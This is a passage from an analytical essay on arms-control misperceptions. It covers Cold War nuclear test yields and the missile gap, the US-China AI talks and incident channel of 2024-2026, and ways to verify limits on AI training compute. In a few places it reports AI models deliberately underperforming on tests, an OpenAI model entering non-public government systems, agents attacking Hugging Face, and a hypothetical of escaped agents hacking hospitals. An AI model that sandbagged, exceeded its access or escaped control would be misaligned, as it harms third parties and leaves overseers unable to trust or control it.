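The formulas differ because the rock under the two sites differs. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress, explained in 1988 that the rock beneath Nevada is hot, possibly partly molten, and absorbs much of an explosion's energy. The cold, solid rock beneath Semipalatinsk transmits that energy strongly, so the same bomb produces a stronger seismic signal there.

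Suppose the Soviet Union tested a 150-kiloton bomb at Semipalatinsk. The logarithm of 150 is 2.176, so the magnitude would be 4.45 + 0.75 × 2.176, or 6.082. An analyst who used the Nevada formula would calculate (6.082 − 3.92) ÷ 0.81 = 2.669, the logarithm of about 467 kilotons, so a legal test would seem to be more than three times the limit.

*Yields of US and Soviet nuclear tests* (Evernden and Marsh, 1987) uses a slightly different Nevada formula, which gives about 450 kilotons. To get the right answer, the analyst would have to subtract about 0.4 from the Soviet magnitude before using the Nevada formula.

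The United States had already seen this error in one of its own tests. In 1965 it exploded an 80-kiloton bomb under an Alaskan island, where the rock also transmits seismic waves well, and the Nevada formula put the yield at 300 kilotons.

When the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests took effect in 1976, the US Air Force centre that monitors foreign tests began to report Soviet explosions well above it. President Carter's administration protested privately, and Moscow denied the charge. In 1977 the centre's scientific panel agreed that the estimates needed a correction but recommended only about half of what the data suggested. Evernden and Marsh put the government's correction at 0.2 magnitude units, although evidence at the time supported at least 0.4.

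| Correction subtracted from the magnitude | Estimated yield of a true 150-kiloton test |
|---|---|
| None | 467 kilotons |
| 0.2 | 264 kilotons |
| 0.4 | 150 kilotons |

Van der Vink and Paine say the panel chose the low figure because it wanted to be fairly sure of not underestimating Soviet tests. This precaution is sensible when planning against a Soviet surprise, but it is a bad way to judge treaty compliance because it makes legal tests look illegal.

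From 1981 the American government repeatedly accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations. In 1988 the head of the US arms control agency treated American uncertainty as evidence of Soviet guilt when he told Congress that the government called violations likely because it could not yet verify Soviet compliance beyond reasonable doubt.

Officials also misrepresented the random error in the measurements. At the time they described seismic estimates as accurate to within a factor of two, meaning that 95 percent of measurements of a 150-kiloton test would fall between 75 and 300 kilotons. Defence officials told Congress that a test measured at 150 kilotons could therefore really be 300. But a 300-kiloton test would have only about one chance in 40 of measuring 150 or less, and the same chance of measuring 600 or more, so a government planning to cheat could not count on a low measurement.

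The Office of Technology Assessment found that about 10 of more than 200 Soviet nuclear tests could have best yield estimates above the 150-kiloton limit. When analysts applied the same methods to American tests, about as many seemed to exceed it. Random error would produce this pattern even if both countries had stayed within the limit.

Some Soviet tests may still have been illegal. Even with a correction of 0.45, Evernden and Marsh calculated an average of about 175 kilotons for the largest tests at Semipalatinsk since 1978, though they note that small errors in the formulas could explain the excess over the legal limit. The two governments had also agreed to tolerate one or two slight, accidental breaches a year.

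Some people thought the correction itself was the mistake. The Heritage Foundation's *The Flawed Test Ban Treaty* argues that Carter's officials introduced it to avoid confronting Moscow. The Alaskan test is strong evidence against this, because American officials had no reason to make excuses for an American bomb.

The error made it easier to oppose the treaty, but other motives also delayed ratification. Carter set the treaty aside because he wanted to ban all nuclear tests. The Reagan and Bush administrations did not want a total ban, and van der Vink and Paine argue that they used doubts about verification to delay one. Neither writer was neutral, since Paine worked for the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group that had placed seismic stations near the Soviet site, and van der Vink worked for a seismology consortium. But they also quote a former Pentagon official who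 said in 1988 that time spent on methods irrelevant to a total ban would make it easier to resist one.

The treaty required each country, after ratification, to give the other the yields of two tests from each testing area. These data would have let American scientists work out the right correction. But senators hesitated to ratify because they doubted the measurements, and the delay kept scientists from getting the data they needed to improve them.

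### The 1988 Joint Verification Experiment

In August and September 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union each measured a nuclear explosion at the other's test site. The Americans used a method called CORRTEX, in which engineers lower an electrical cable into a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable from the bottom up, and how quickly the cable shortens shows how fast the shock wave is travelling. The engineers estimate the yield from that speed and the properties of the rock.

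The first explosion, in Nevada, embarrassed the Americans. According to the Washington Post, CORRTEX measured the yield at 155 to 163 kilotons, over the limit. TASS, the Soviet news agency, reported that Soviet seismic stations had measured 140, the planned yield, using the kind of method American officials considered unreliable. The State Department said the test was legal. It probably was, because CORRTEX could be wrong by 30 percent, but the United States had not given the Soviet Union the same benefit of the doubt.

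The second explosion took place at Semipalatinsk on 14 September. Priestley, Walter and colleagues (1990), in *Regional seismic recordings of the Soviet nuclear explosion*, estimated its yield at 118 kilotons from their recordings at four stations within 750 kilometres. They used a Nevada formula, but for a different kind of wave, which travels through the Earth's crust and so avoids the hot rock deeper down.

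The experiment let both sides compare measurements taken close to a bomb with readings from far away. Once scientists know an explosion's yield and its magnitude, they can find a site's correction by subtraction. That June, the two governments had also exchanged data on past tests. However, Washington refused to publish the Soviet yields, even though Moscow had reportedly agreed to their release, so outside scientists could not use them to check the American charges.

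President Reagan drew a narrower lesson from the experiment. He said in a statement (Reagan Library, 1988) that it had shown CORRTEX worked and that this should persuade the Soviet Union to accept its routine use. A few months earlier, the Office of Technology Assessment had concluded that seismic methods could be about as accurate as CORRTEX once scientists had calibrated the site. CORRTEX also needs a cable beside the bomb, so it cannot detect a secret test.

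Negotiators then agreed on new rules permitting measurements at the test sites. In February 1990 the Bush administration stopped calling violations "likely" and wrote only that "past evidence suggested" some tests had been too large. The Senate approved the treaty unanimously that September. The experiment probably helped, but the Cold War was also ending, and the Soviet Union had allowed American seismic stations on its territory since 1986.

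### The missile gap

In 1957 the Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM) and launched Sputnik, the first satellite. That December, American intelligence agencies predicted that the Soviets would have up to ten prototype ICBMs ready for use by mid-1959. In August 1958 they judged that the Soviet Union could have 100 in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962.

These larger figures were easy to misread as predictions of what Soviet leaders would order. The State Department's *National Intelligence Estimate* explains that analysts had taken "arbitrarily-selected quantities" of missiles and estimated when the Soviet Union could have that many ready. They were judging what Soviet industry could do.

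CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* describes the gap as the difference between the missiles that the United States then planned to have and those it expected the Soviet Union to build, rather than a difference between existing forces. American officials knew their evidence was weak. A paper in CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* calls it an "unpleasant fact" that they did not know precisely how many ICBMs the Soviet Union had.

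John F. Kennedy made the missile gap an issue in his 1960 campaign for president. Historians still debate whether he believed the gap existed or didn't question it because it was politically useful.

Satellite photographs settled whether the missile gap existed. The United States had few well-placed spies in the Soviet Union, but its first photographic spy satellite programme, Corona, had its first success in August 1960. CHISE's *Missile gap* recounts how Kennedy's new defence secretary, Robert McNamara, examined the photographs in January 1961 with his deputy, Roswell Gilpatric, who strongly believed in the gap. Soviet missile launchers were large and should have been easy to see, but the photographs showed none. In February McNamara said there was no evidence of a large Soviet effort to build ICBMs.

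Ruling out missiles in places the satellites had not yet photographed took longer. A September 1961 estimate put the Soviet force at no more than 25 ICBMs, still well above the four it is now thought to have had. According to Day's *Of myths and missiles*, not until late that year did a satellite mission definitively prove that no missiles were hidden in unexplored parts of Siberia.

The effect on American building is harder to establish. The Eisenhower and Kennedy administrations both made policy in response to the supposed Soviet lead, so belief in that lead probably caused some of the American build-up. But in March 1961, a month after McNamara's statement, Kennedy asked Congress for more missile submarines and more capacity to build Minuteman ICBMs. The United States eventually deployed 1,000 Minutemen, most of them after its government knew it was ahead. The mistake may have helped start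 the build-up, but it cannot explain its eventual size.

In a 1968 draft paper, the CIA said its estimates had contributed to the missile gap crisis but had not caused it. It attributed the crisis to the impression that Soviet advances had made on analysts, politicians and the public. The agency had an interest in sharing the blame, but its analysts had been more careful than many of the people who repeated their numbers.

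### What the cases can show, and how AI differs

Three cases cannot show how often misperception damages arms control. Nobody studies misperceptions that were never discovered, and few people study those that changed nothing, so the known cases are mostly ones that seemed to matter. Historians also cannot observe what would have happened if Soviet leaders had believed Nixon or if American seismologists had used the right correction in 1976.

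The cases are better evidence of how an error affects decisions. The three errors were useful to Soviet scientists who wanted money, American opponents of a test ban, and a presidential candidate, respectively. This makes it hard to tell how much each belief changed policy and how much people repeated it because they already wanted the policy. The timing helps a little, because American officials kept accusing Moscow for years after they had evidence of their error, and kept building missiles after the gap had disappeared. In both cases, something besides the false belief was sustaining the policy.

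AI would be harder to check than missiles or large nuclear tests. A satellite can photograph a data centre as easily as a missile launcher, but the picture does not show whether the computers inside are training a dangerous model or running an ordinary chatbot. Training a model also does not produce seismic waves that other countries can detect, as a large nuclear test does.

AI capabilities are also harder to measure than bomb yields. A yield is one number, and the rock under the test site in Kazakhstan doesn't change, so once scientists have worked out how it affects seismic readings, they can keep using the same correction. An AI model has many abilities, its results depend on how it is tested, and some models have deliberately underperformed on tests. Even a careful comparison of American and Chinese models may be out of date within months.

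Biological weapons are the closest of the three cases to AI, because the same laboratory can do civilian or military work and outsiders can't easily tell which. But training a frontier model takes a huge number of chips and a lot of electricity, which are harder to hide than flasks of anthrax. Companies also release many of their models, so American officials can test DeepSeek's, whereas Western laboratories could not order samples from Biopreparat. The comparison is closer for unreleased models.

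Governments ran the weapons programmes in all three cases, so someone in Washington or Moscow knew the truth about their own side. But private companies build most frontier AI, so an American official could sincerely but wrongly assure Beijing that no American company was training a certain kind of model.

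## What the US-China AI talks show

American and Chinese officials have been discussing AI risks since 2024. Researchers do not yet have archives or defectors' testimony about these talks, as they eventually did for the Cold War cases, but both governments have published accounts of the main meetings. The accounts mostly match but differ on a few important points, such as whether Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2026 to keep humans involved in military decisions.

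### From Geneva to Beijing

The first official talks on AI took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to hold them. The delegations issued no joint statement. The White House said afterwards it had raised the misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese foreign ministry said that it had objected to American restrictions on Chinese AI, and that the United Nations should be the main forum for governing the technology.

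In Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The promise required little of either country, since neither had announced a plan to hand that decision to AI, and it came with no means of verification. But it was specific, and both governments included it in their accounts of the meeting.

The Geneva talks had no second round before Biden left office in January 2025. Trump and Xi revived the idea of talks during Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. According to Tsinghua University's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S*, they agreed to launch a dialogue between the two governments. Lim and Kok report that the two leaders discussed a dialogue but did not formalise it. Both accounts could be right if the leaders agreed in principle and left the arrangements for later.

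Chinese scholars wanted more than an agreement to talk. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) discussed whether the two countries could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation and risk management.

### The September agreement

On 20 September 2026 the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, met China's vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York. Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations. The two countries had already held official talks on AI in Geneva. Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) more accurately described the planned meeting as the first under Trump's administration.

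Diplomats and security officials had run the Geneva talks, but the two chief trade negotiators, Bessent and He, were now the leads on AI, according to China's state broadcaster, CCTV. In October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the new dialogue would meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman, Mao Ning, suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, Beijing Daily reported. Her answer may only mean that another ministry was handling the matter, but an American who thinks of China as a single actor could take it for evasion.

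Trump and Xi approved the dialogue and an incident channel during Xi's visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) contains China's list of results. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list, a White House fact sheet.

| | American text | Chinese text |
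|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Subject | risks and benefits related to SI | risks and benefits related to AI |
| Next exchange | by November 2026 | in November 2026 |
| Incident channel | for SI incidents | for AI incidents |

The two governments clearly meant the same agreement, but they used different names for its subject. Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks the word "artificial" makes intelligence sound fake. The White House said both countries had agreed to use his term, but Xinhua's list does not include this point and uses "AI" throughout.

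The American text uses "superintelligence" differently from AI researchers, who use it to mean AI far more capable than people. A Chinese official who took the text literally could conclude that the channel covers only machines that do not exist yet. The negotiators presumably know that it covers more, but the person who has to decide whether to send a warning may not have been one of them.

Neither text names the participants in the November exchange. Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary by the Chinese state-media account Yuyuan Tantian, reports that time had been short in September and that Chinese negotiators wanted to discuss specifics in November. On 17 November the governments had still not announced a date, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). A week later, a caption in Gilad Abiri's (2026) essay in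 Caixin, a Chinese business magazine, still gave November as the planned date.

It is unclear whether officials held a separate session that month. The Korea Times had taken the American wording to mean the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen. If that meeting counted, the two governments kept their promise, but probably without doing much of the detailed work that the Chinese negotiators had put off.

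### Military AI after the Shenzhen summit

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

Beijing's account of the meeting does not confirm this. In the official report, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi urged the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". The report presents this as Xi's view, not as an agreement between the presidents, and does not mention military decisions. It does record a separate agreement to draw up an action plan for the relationship.

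Official summit reports leave out a great deal, so China's silence is not a denial. Trump and Xi may have reached an understanding that Beijing chose not to publish, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into a specific commitment. But Beijing did publish the promise about nuclear weapons after the Lima meeting, which makes the 2026 omission more noticeable.

Bessent's wording also varied. He first said that humans should be involved in "any military decisions", then that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that independently chose and destroyed a single truck would violate the first version but perhaps not the second. Being "involved" can also mean very little, since it could include approving a long list of targets without reading it. Nine days after the summit, Udinmwen (2026) noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military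 AI* that neither side had explained how the arrangement would work.

The American side has reported this agreement, but Beijing has not confirmed it. An American official who treats it as a Chinese commitment could later accuse China of breaking a promise that China does not think it made.

### What the incident channel would have to do

Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had said which incidents would justify using the channel or what each side would tell the other. EconoTimes added in November that public statements did not explain who would staff it or what should happen after an alert.

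The published terms do not indicate whether Washington should tell Beijing about an incident like one OpenAI reported. OpenAI said that during an internal exercise in June 2026, one of its models got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service. The company found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident is hard to classify because it involved an American model in a third country's system and caused no known harm.

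Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University told Lim and Kok that the channel would need designated contacts, a way to classify incidents and emergency procedures. Yuyuan Tantian's list is similar but adds deadlines, as well as consequences for governments that fail to report. ChinaTechNews' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) describes a speech on 10 November in which Bessent said he also expected the two sides to compare how they test advanced models before release.

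A warning is mainly meant to stop one side from mistaking an accident for an attack. In a Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article cited by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche worries that this mistake could still happen without shared criteria.

Suppose a Chinese company's AI agents escape and start breaking into American hospital networks. American officials at first think there is a 30 percent chance that Beijing ordered it. They expect Beijing to send a warning after 90 percent of accidents and, as cover, after 20 percent of deliberate attacks. If a warning arrives, their estimate of the chance that the attack was deliberate falls to about 9 percent (0.06 ÷ 0.69). If no warning arrives, it rises to about 77 percent (0.24 ÷ 0.31).

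But Beijing can warn only about accidents it has heard of. If Chinese companies tell the government about half of their accidents in time, it will send warnings after 45 percent of all accidents instead of 90 percent. Silence should then raise the estimated chance of an attack only to about 38 percent. Officials who assume that Beijing always knows what Chinese companies are doing would be twice as sure of an attack as they should be.

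In this example, silence on the channel becomes dangerous if American officials overestimate how centralised China is. Chinese officials could make the same mistake about Washington and American companies. Lim and Kok note that the plan leaves out the private sector, although companies would usually be the first to know about an accident. Rules requiring companies to report accidents quickly to their own governments might therefore help as much as the channel between the capitals.

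Earlier hotlines between the two countries have a poor record. In 1999 American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts afterwards. A phone call might not have been enough, because many people in China have never believed the American explanation that the bombing was an accident. Manoj Harjani, a researcher in Singapore whom Lim and Kok interviewed, thinks the governments could readily set up the new channel but doubts that they will use it effectively.

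### Rivalry during the talks

Some tensions persisted while the governments negotiated. On 8 September, twelve days before Bessent met He, three US agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of copying American models through distillation. The agencies wrote that the firms had probably acted with "Chinese government awareness". Readers could easily mistake this for the more serious charge that the government had directed the copying.

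Bessent was among the most outspoken officials on the race with China. In June, he called China getting ahead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, 2026, *America’s ‘biggest risk’ on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*). In September, he said "nothing else would matter" if China won the race (Gonzalez, 2026, *US ramps up China rhetoric ahead of upcoming meeting*). He proposed the incident channel less than two weeks later.

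On 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced chips, including those in foreign data centres where Chinese companies had been renting computing power. The two governments could evidently discuss accidents and disagree over chip restrictions in the same week. This is some evidence that they can reach agreements without first trusting each other, although they had agreed on very little.

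### September at the United Nations

On 22 September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. The next day, several speakers asked the Security Council for something close to international control of AI. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) describes their speeches.

Amodei proposed that governments start with small agreements every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. They would then develop ways to verify each other's promises, and later a global alert system. Sam Altman of OpenAI also asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents. He said his company had slowed its own development before and would do so again, which weakens the common argument that competition prevents companies from slowing down.

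Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chaired the UN's scientific panel on AI, called for AI that "demonstrably remains under our control". He was asking for proof of control, which Trump and Xi did not call for in what they later announced.

Other speakers worried about who would benefit from safety rules. Clement Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, thought the greater danger was that a few companies and countries would control AI. Pakistan's foreign minister warned that safety measures must not become "instruments of denial of technology". Pakistan is a founding member of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July with 29 member countries, none of them a major Western democracy.

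On 24 September, hours before meeting Xi, Trump posted that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Later that day, standing beside Trump, Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to manage AI and keep it under human control. China already has binding AI rules and is writing more, which does not fit Trump's claim either. Trump may have misunderstood China's position or found it useful to claim Chinese support for his own position.

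Roytburg writes that Xi's phrase about human control echoed the Security Council speeches almost word for word. But China had used nearly the same phrase in its Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. Xi was repeating an established Chinese position, though a reader who knew only the events of that week might think he was adopting Western language to please his hosts.

### How Chinese observers read American policy

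Chinese officials and commentators tend to describe American AI policy as an attempt to hold China back. Some treat American talk of safety as a cover for this effort, as the Global Times did with Amodei's essay. George Chen of The Asia Group told Lim and Kok that China sees America's "zero sum" mindset as the main problem. This is Chen's summary, not an official's own words, but it matches the complaints Beijing made after the Geneva talks.

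Chinese officials can find plenty of support in American documents for the view that the United States wants to stay ahead of China and slow it down where it can. That is a correct reading of the AI Action Plan, which the Trump administration published in July 2025 under the title *Winning the Race*. The plan describes "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance" as a national security imperative, and recommends stricter enforcement of chip controls and efforts to counter Chinese influence in international bodies.

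The evidence that safety is the pretext is much weaker. Trump's officials mostly defend the chip controls by citing national security and the need to win, and they have resisted new safety rules at home. A government using safety as an excuse would probably talk about it more.

American officials seem to regard the lead in AI as zero-sum but accidents as a shared problem. Bessent's remark that nothing else would matter if China won implies that only one country can lead in AI. Yet the administration still lets China buy Nvidia's H200 chip under licence, and Bessent says he wants to reduce American dependence on China without cutting economic ties. He also told CNBC that keeping humans involved in major military operations had "nothing to do with competition".

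The AI Action Plan shows the same mixture. It tells agencies to test advanced models for national security risks and to support research into how AI systems work and how to control them. Someone who read only the passages on dominance would miss this, just as an American who read only the Chinese rules on political content would miss China's warnings about loss of control.

Asia Times (2026) reports that some Chinese commentators instead thought Washington had asked for the September talks because it feared Beijing was gaining the upper hand, particularly after China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries at a Shanghai conference on 17 July. Bessent's comments show that American officials do fear falling behind. But Trump and Xi had already discussed an AI dialogue in May, so the partnerships cannot have been the original reason for it. The same commentators predicted that Washington would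 tighten its controls on Chinese AI, which it did in November.

### The Brookings-Tsinghua dialogue and its glossary

American and Chinese experts outside government began trying to clear up misunderstandings before officials started talking. Since 2019, the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy have run a Track II dialogue on AI and national security. Participants in Track II talks are experts and former officials who do not formally represent their governments, so they can discuss ideas that a serving diplomat could not mention without appearing to make an offer.

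Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) is a conversation recorded in June with R. David Edelman, who had taken part for seven years. It covers the prospects for new official talks and both countries' concern about AI that helps people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons. Official talks later that year dealt with some of the same subjects.

The participants in the dialogue also wrote a shared glossary of AI terms so that each side knew what the other meant. Yuyuan Tantian argues that the governments need to do something similar before they can do much else. They cannot agree on when to send a warning unless they agree on what counts as a "major risk" or a serious loss of control.

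Translation alone is not enough when a word like *anquan* can mean either safety or security. Chinese writers add other words when they need to be precise. *Wangluo anquan* is cybersecurity, *guojia anquan* is national security, and *gongneng anquan* is the engineering term for equipment that does not fail dangerously. When Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in 2025, many people saw a change of priorities, but the ordinary Chinese translation of both names is the same.

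The ambiguity probably affects the official report from Shenzhen too. In the English version, Xi wanted to guard against the "security risks" of AI. An American reader might think of espionage or hacking, but the Chinese phrase would naturally include accidents and loss of control. Translating *anquan* as "safety" can also mislead, by making a statement about political control sound closer to Western concerns than it is.

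A glossary can correct errors of this kind, but it cannot make anyone use the agreed words, as the White House showed when it replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" and gave the dialogue two names. It also cannot settle disagreements over policy, since two governments could define "export control" the same way and still argue about whether the United States should impose any.

Experts who spend seven years in a dialogue are not typical either. They probably believe in dialogue already, and may understand the other country much better than the officials who make decisions. The glossary is therefore better evidence of what patient specialists can achieve than of what the two governments understood in September 2026.

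### Why the governments agreed

Better mutual understanding may explain the agreement, but if it was the main cause, it had not spread very far. The Track II experts had done preparatory work, and some officials may have learned from them. However, the official talks lapsed after Geneva despite the glossary. In the week of the agreement, Trump publicly misdescribed China's position on AI, and the two governments could not agree on one name for what they were discussing.

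Fear is a more convincing explanation for the incident channel. In July 2026 about 700 of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, and two months later Bessent proposed that the two countries warn each other about incidents that threaten national security. An agreement to exchange warnings fits that kind of danger. Yuyuan Tantian also gave escaped models as the reason for the channel, which suggests that people close to the Chinese government had similar worries.

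However, the attack cannot explain why the governments began to talk, because Trump and Xi had discussed an AI dialogue two months earlier. It also did not persuade Trump to accept safety rules at home, an idea he dismissed on the morning of 24 September with the words "Our guardrail is the DOJ!" (the Justice Department).

The leaders also had reasons that had little to do with AI. The September agreement came with lower tariffs on $30 billion of goods in each direction, Chinese purchases of American coal and two giant pandas for Atlanta's zoo. Xi wanted looser chip controls. Trump's party then lost badly in the November midterm elections. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) reports that a deal on farm goods could have helped him in agricultural states. Both men wanted their summits to look successful, and an incident channel with no agreed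 rules was easy to announce.

An interest in good headlines explains the timing well, since each step on AI came at or just before a meeting between the presidents. It also explains the vagueness. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts valued the working groups it set up. But that interest does not explain why the leaders chose AI incidents over some other harmless subject.

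In the most plausible account, both the leaders' interests and fear played a part: the summits determined when the governments agreed, and the summer's incidents helped determine what they agreed on. The case that better understanding contributed is the weakest, but its effects would also be the hardest for outsiders to see. For example, a fact sheet would not show that a negotiator avoided a quarrel because a Tsinghua colleague had once explained a word.

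One sequence of events is not enough to separate these causes, because too much changed at once. Between Geneva and Washington, the United States got a new president, AI became far more capable, trade officials took over the talks, and AI agents began to break into real systems. There is no comparison case without the attack on Hugging Face or without the summits. The negotiators' records would help, particularly if early drafts showed which side changed its position and why.

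The governments' behaviour after the summits may be more revealing. Trump and Xi expect to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, where trade will probably dominate once more. If officials work out reporting rules in a month with no summit, the leaders' wish for good headlines will be a less convincing explanation. If the channel still has no staff or rules when the next serious accident happens, the announcement will seem to have been the main point.

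## What verifying an AI agreement requires knowing about a rival

The incident channel that Trump and Xi approved only requires each government to report accidents. A limit on AI development would require much more, because each government would have to show that nobody in its country was secretly breaking the limit. Researchers have proposed many ways to check this, and almost all of them depend on knowing who in the other country owns the chips, keeps the records and enforces the rules.

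### A limit on training compute

Suppose the United States and China agree that nobody may use more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train an AI model. This total is the model's training compute, and more of it generally makes a model more capable. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight sets of proposals for AI agreements. Four would ban training above a specific total, with limits ranging from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations.

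Compute appeals to negotiators because it leaves physical traces, such as chips and electricity bills. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements, while no comparable method can show in advance whether an AI system will cause harm. A compute limit avoids this difficulty by measuring the computation used in training instead of the danger. But training methods keep improving, so a model trained within the limit in 2028 could be more dangerous than one that exceeded it in 2026.

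*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which companies would have to declare which large groups of chips they own and what they used them for. "Large" means thousands of high-end chips, working for months. Because the declarations would include the models, their training data and the code, companies would submit them through technology that lets inspectors test this material without seeing it.

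For example, a company might declare a model with 1 trillion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and 15 trillion tokens (pieces of text) of training data. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter per token, so the total is 9 × 10²⁵ operations, just under the limit. If the company has 50,000 chips that each perform 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the training should have taken about 52 days. If the chips were busy for 90 days, the company would have to explain the other 38, because 90 days of training would be about 1.6 × 10²⁶ operations.

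Inspectors would have to establish that the company did the work it declared, that this work was legal, that the declared chips were used for nothing else, and that there were no undeclared chips. Baker and colleagues note that a cheat would exploit whichever check was weakest.

### Who holds the evidence

Chip makers know how many chips exist. TSMC, a Taiwanese company, manufactures almost all of the most advanced ones, and only three firms make the special memory these chips need. Koopmanschap and Barten think this concentration makes it feasible to track every new chip from the factory. China makes its own AI chips, so its factories would need the same monitoring.

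Chips are harder to track after they are sold. Nvidia's chips can pass through server builders, a few big distributors and many small resellers around the world (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026, *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*). Koopmanschap and Barten cite data that trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to specific companies. Of the rest, the data attribute 1.12 million to China without naming a company. An inspector would need to know which Chinese companies have those chips, and in which buildings.

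Data centre operators know which chips they house and how much power they use. Cloud firms know who rented chips and for how long. Only the laboratory knows what the chips were computing. A laboratory that rented from several cloud firms could divide its work so that no single firm saw use close to the limit. Inspectors would therefore have to combine records from all these companies, some of which compete with one another.

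### Which methods exist

Some ways of checking a compute limit are already in use for other purposes, while others exist only as designs or prototypes.

| Method | What it could check | Status |
|---|---|---|
| On-site inspection | number and location of chips | in use for export controls |
| Satellite images | large undeclared data centres | in use |
| Whistleblowers, interviews, spying | any kind of breach | in use in other fields |
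| Timing a chip's replies | rough location of a chip | possible within about a year |
| Re-running parts of the training | whether a declaration is true | research; fakes remain a problem |
| Power sensors and network taps | undeclared work on declared chips | proposal; equipment not ready |
| Records signed by the chips | exactly what the chips computed | limited version exists; security too weak |

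*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates inspections as deployable now but notes that they take a lot of labour and can't provide continuous monitoring. Inspectors can also be fooled. In 2026, American prosecutors charged three men connected with the server company Super Micro with conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald report that the alleged scheme used dummy servers with fake serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as a law firm's assistant during an inspection.

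Timing a chip's replies to a trusted server would make its location harder to fake, though it would not show what the chip is doing. A signal in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres in a thousandth of a second. If the chip replies within four thousandths of a second, the signal travelled at most 800 kilometres there and back, so the chip is within 400 kilometres of the server. Its owner can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but cannot make it seem closer.

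*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) discusses how inspectors could check that declared chips only run existing models and do not train large new ones. The strongest evidence would come from the chips, which could sign a record of each task. But Baker and colleagues found that people have repeatedly broken the security features of leading companies' chips. Replacing 4 million vulnerable chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

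Whistleblowers can expose violations without any new technology. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4 and Google listed 1,254 to Gemini, so a forbidden project of that kind would have had many potential witnesses. This safeguard is weakening as AI takes over more of the work.

### What could stay hidden

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) assumes that a state might spend billions of dollars to evade verification. The state could build a secret data centre or hide forbidden work in a declared one.

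Researchers measure data centres by how many of Nvidia's H100 chips would match their computing power. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites can find most sites above 10,000 H100s, which need about 10 megawatts of power and conspicuous cooling equipment. But a site with 100 H100s fits in a shipping container. The 10,000 figure rests on a single study, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. In that study, a program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones.

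Whether a small hidden site matters depends on the limit. The table shows how long such a site would take to exceed different limits, again assuming 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per chip each second.

| Size of hidden site | Limit of 10²⁴ | Limit of 10²⁵ | Limit of 10²⁶ | Limit of 10²⁷ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years | 79 years |
| 10,000 H100s | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days | 8 years |
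| 100,000 H100s | 7 hours | 3 days | 29 days | 290 days |

A limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would be nearly impossible to enforce against hidden sites, because a site too small for satellites to find could exceed it in a month. At 10²⁶ FLOP, only large sites pose much danger. But Koopmanschap and Barten think inspectors could not rule out a site that a government had disguised, even one with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

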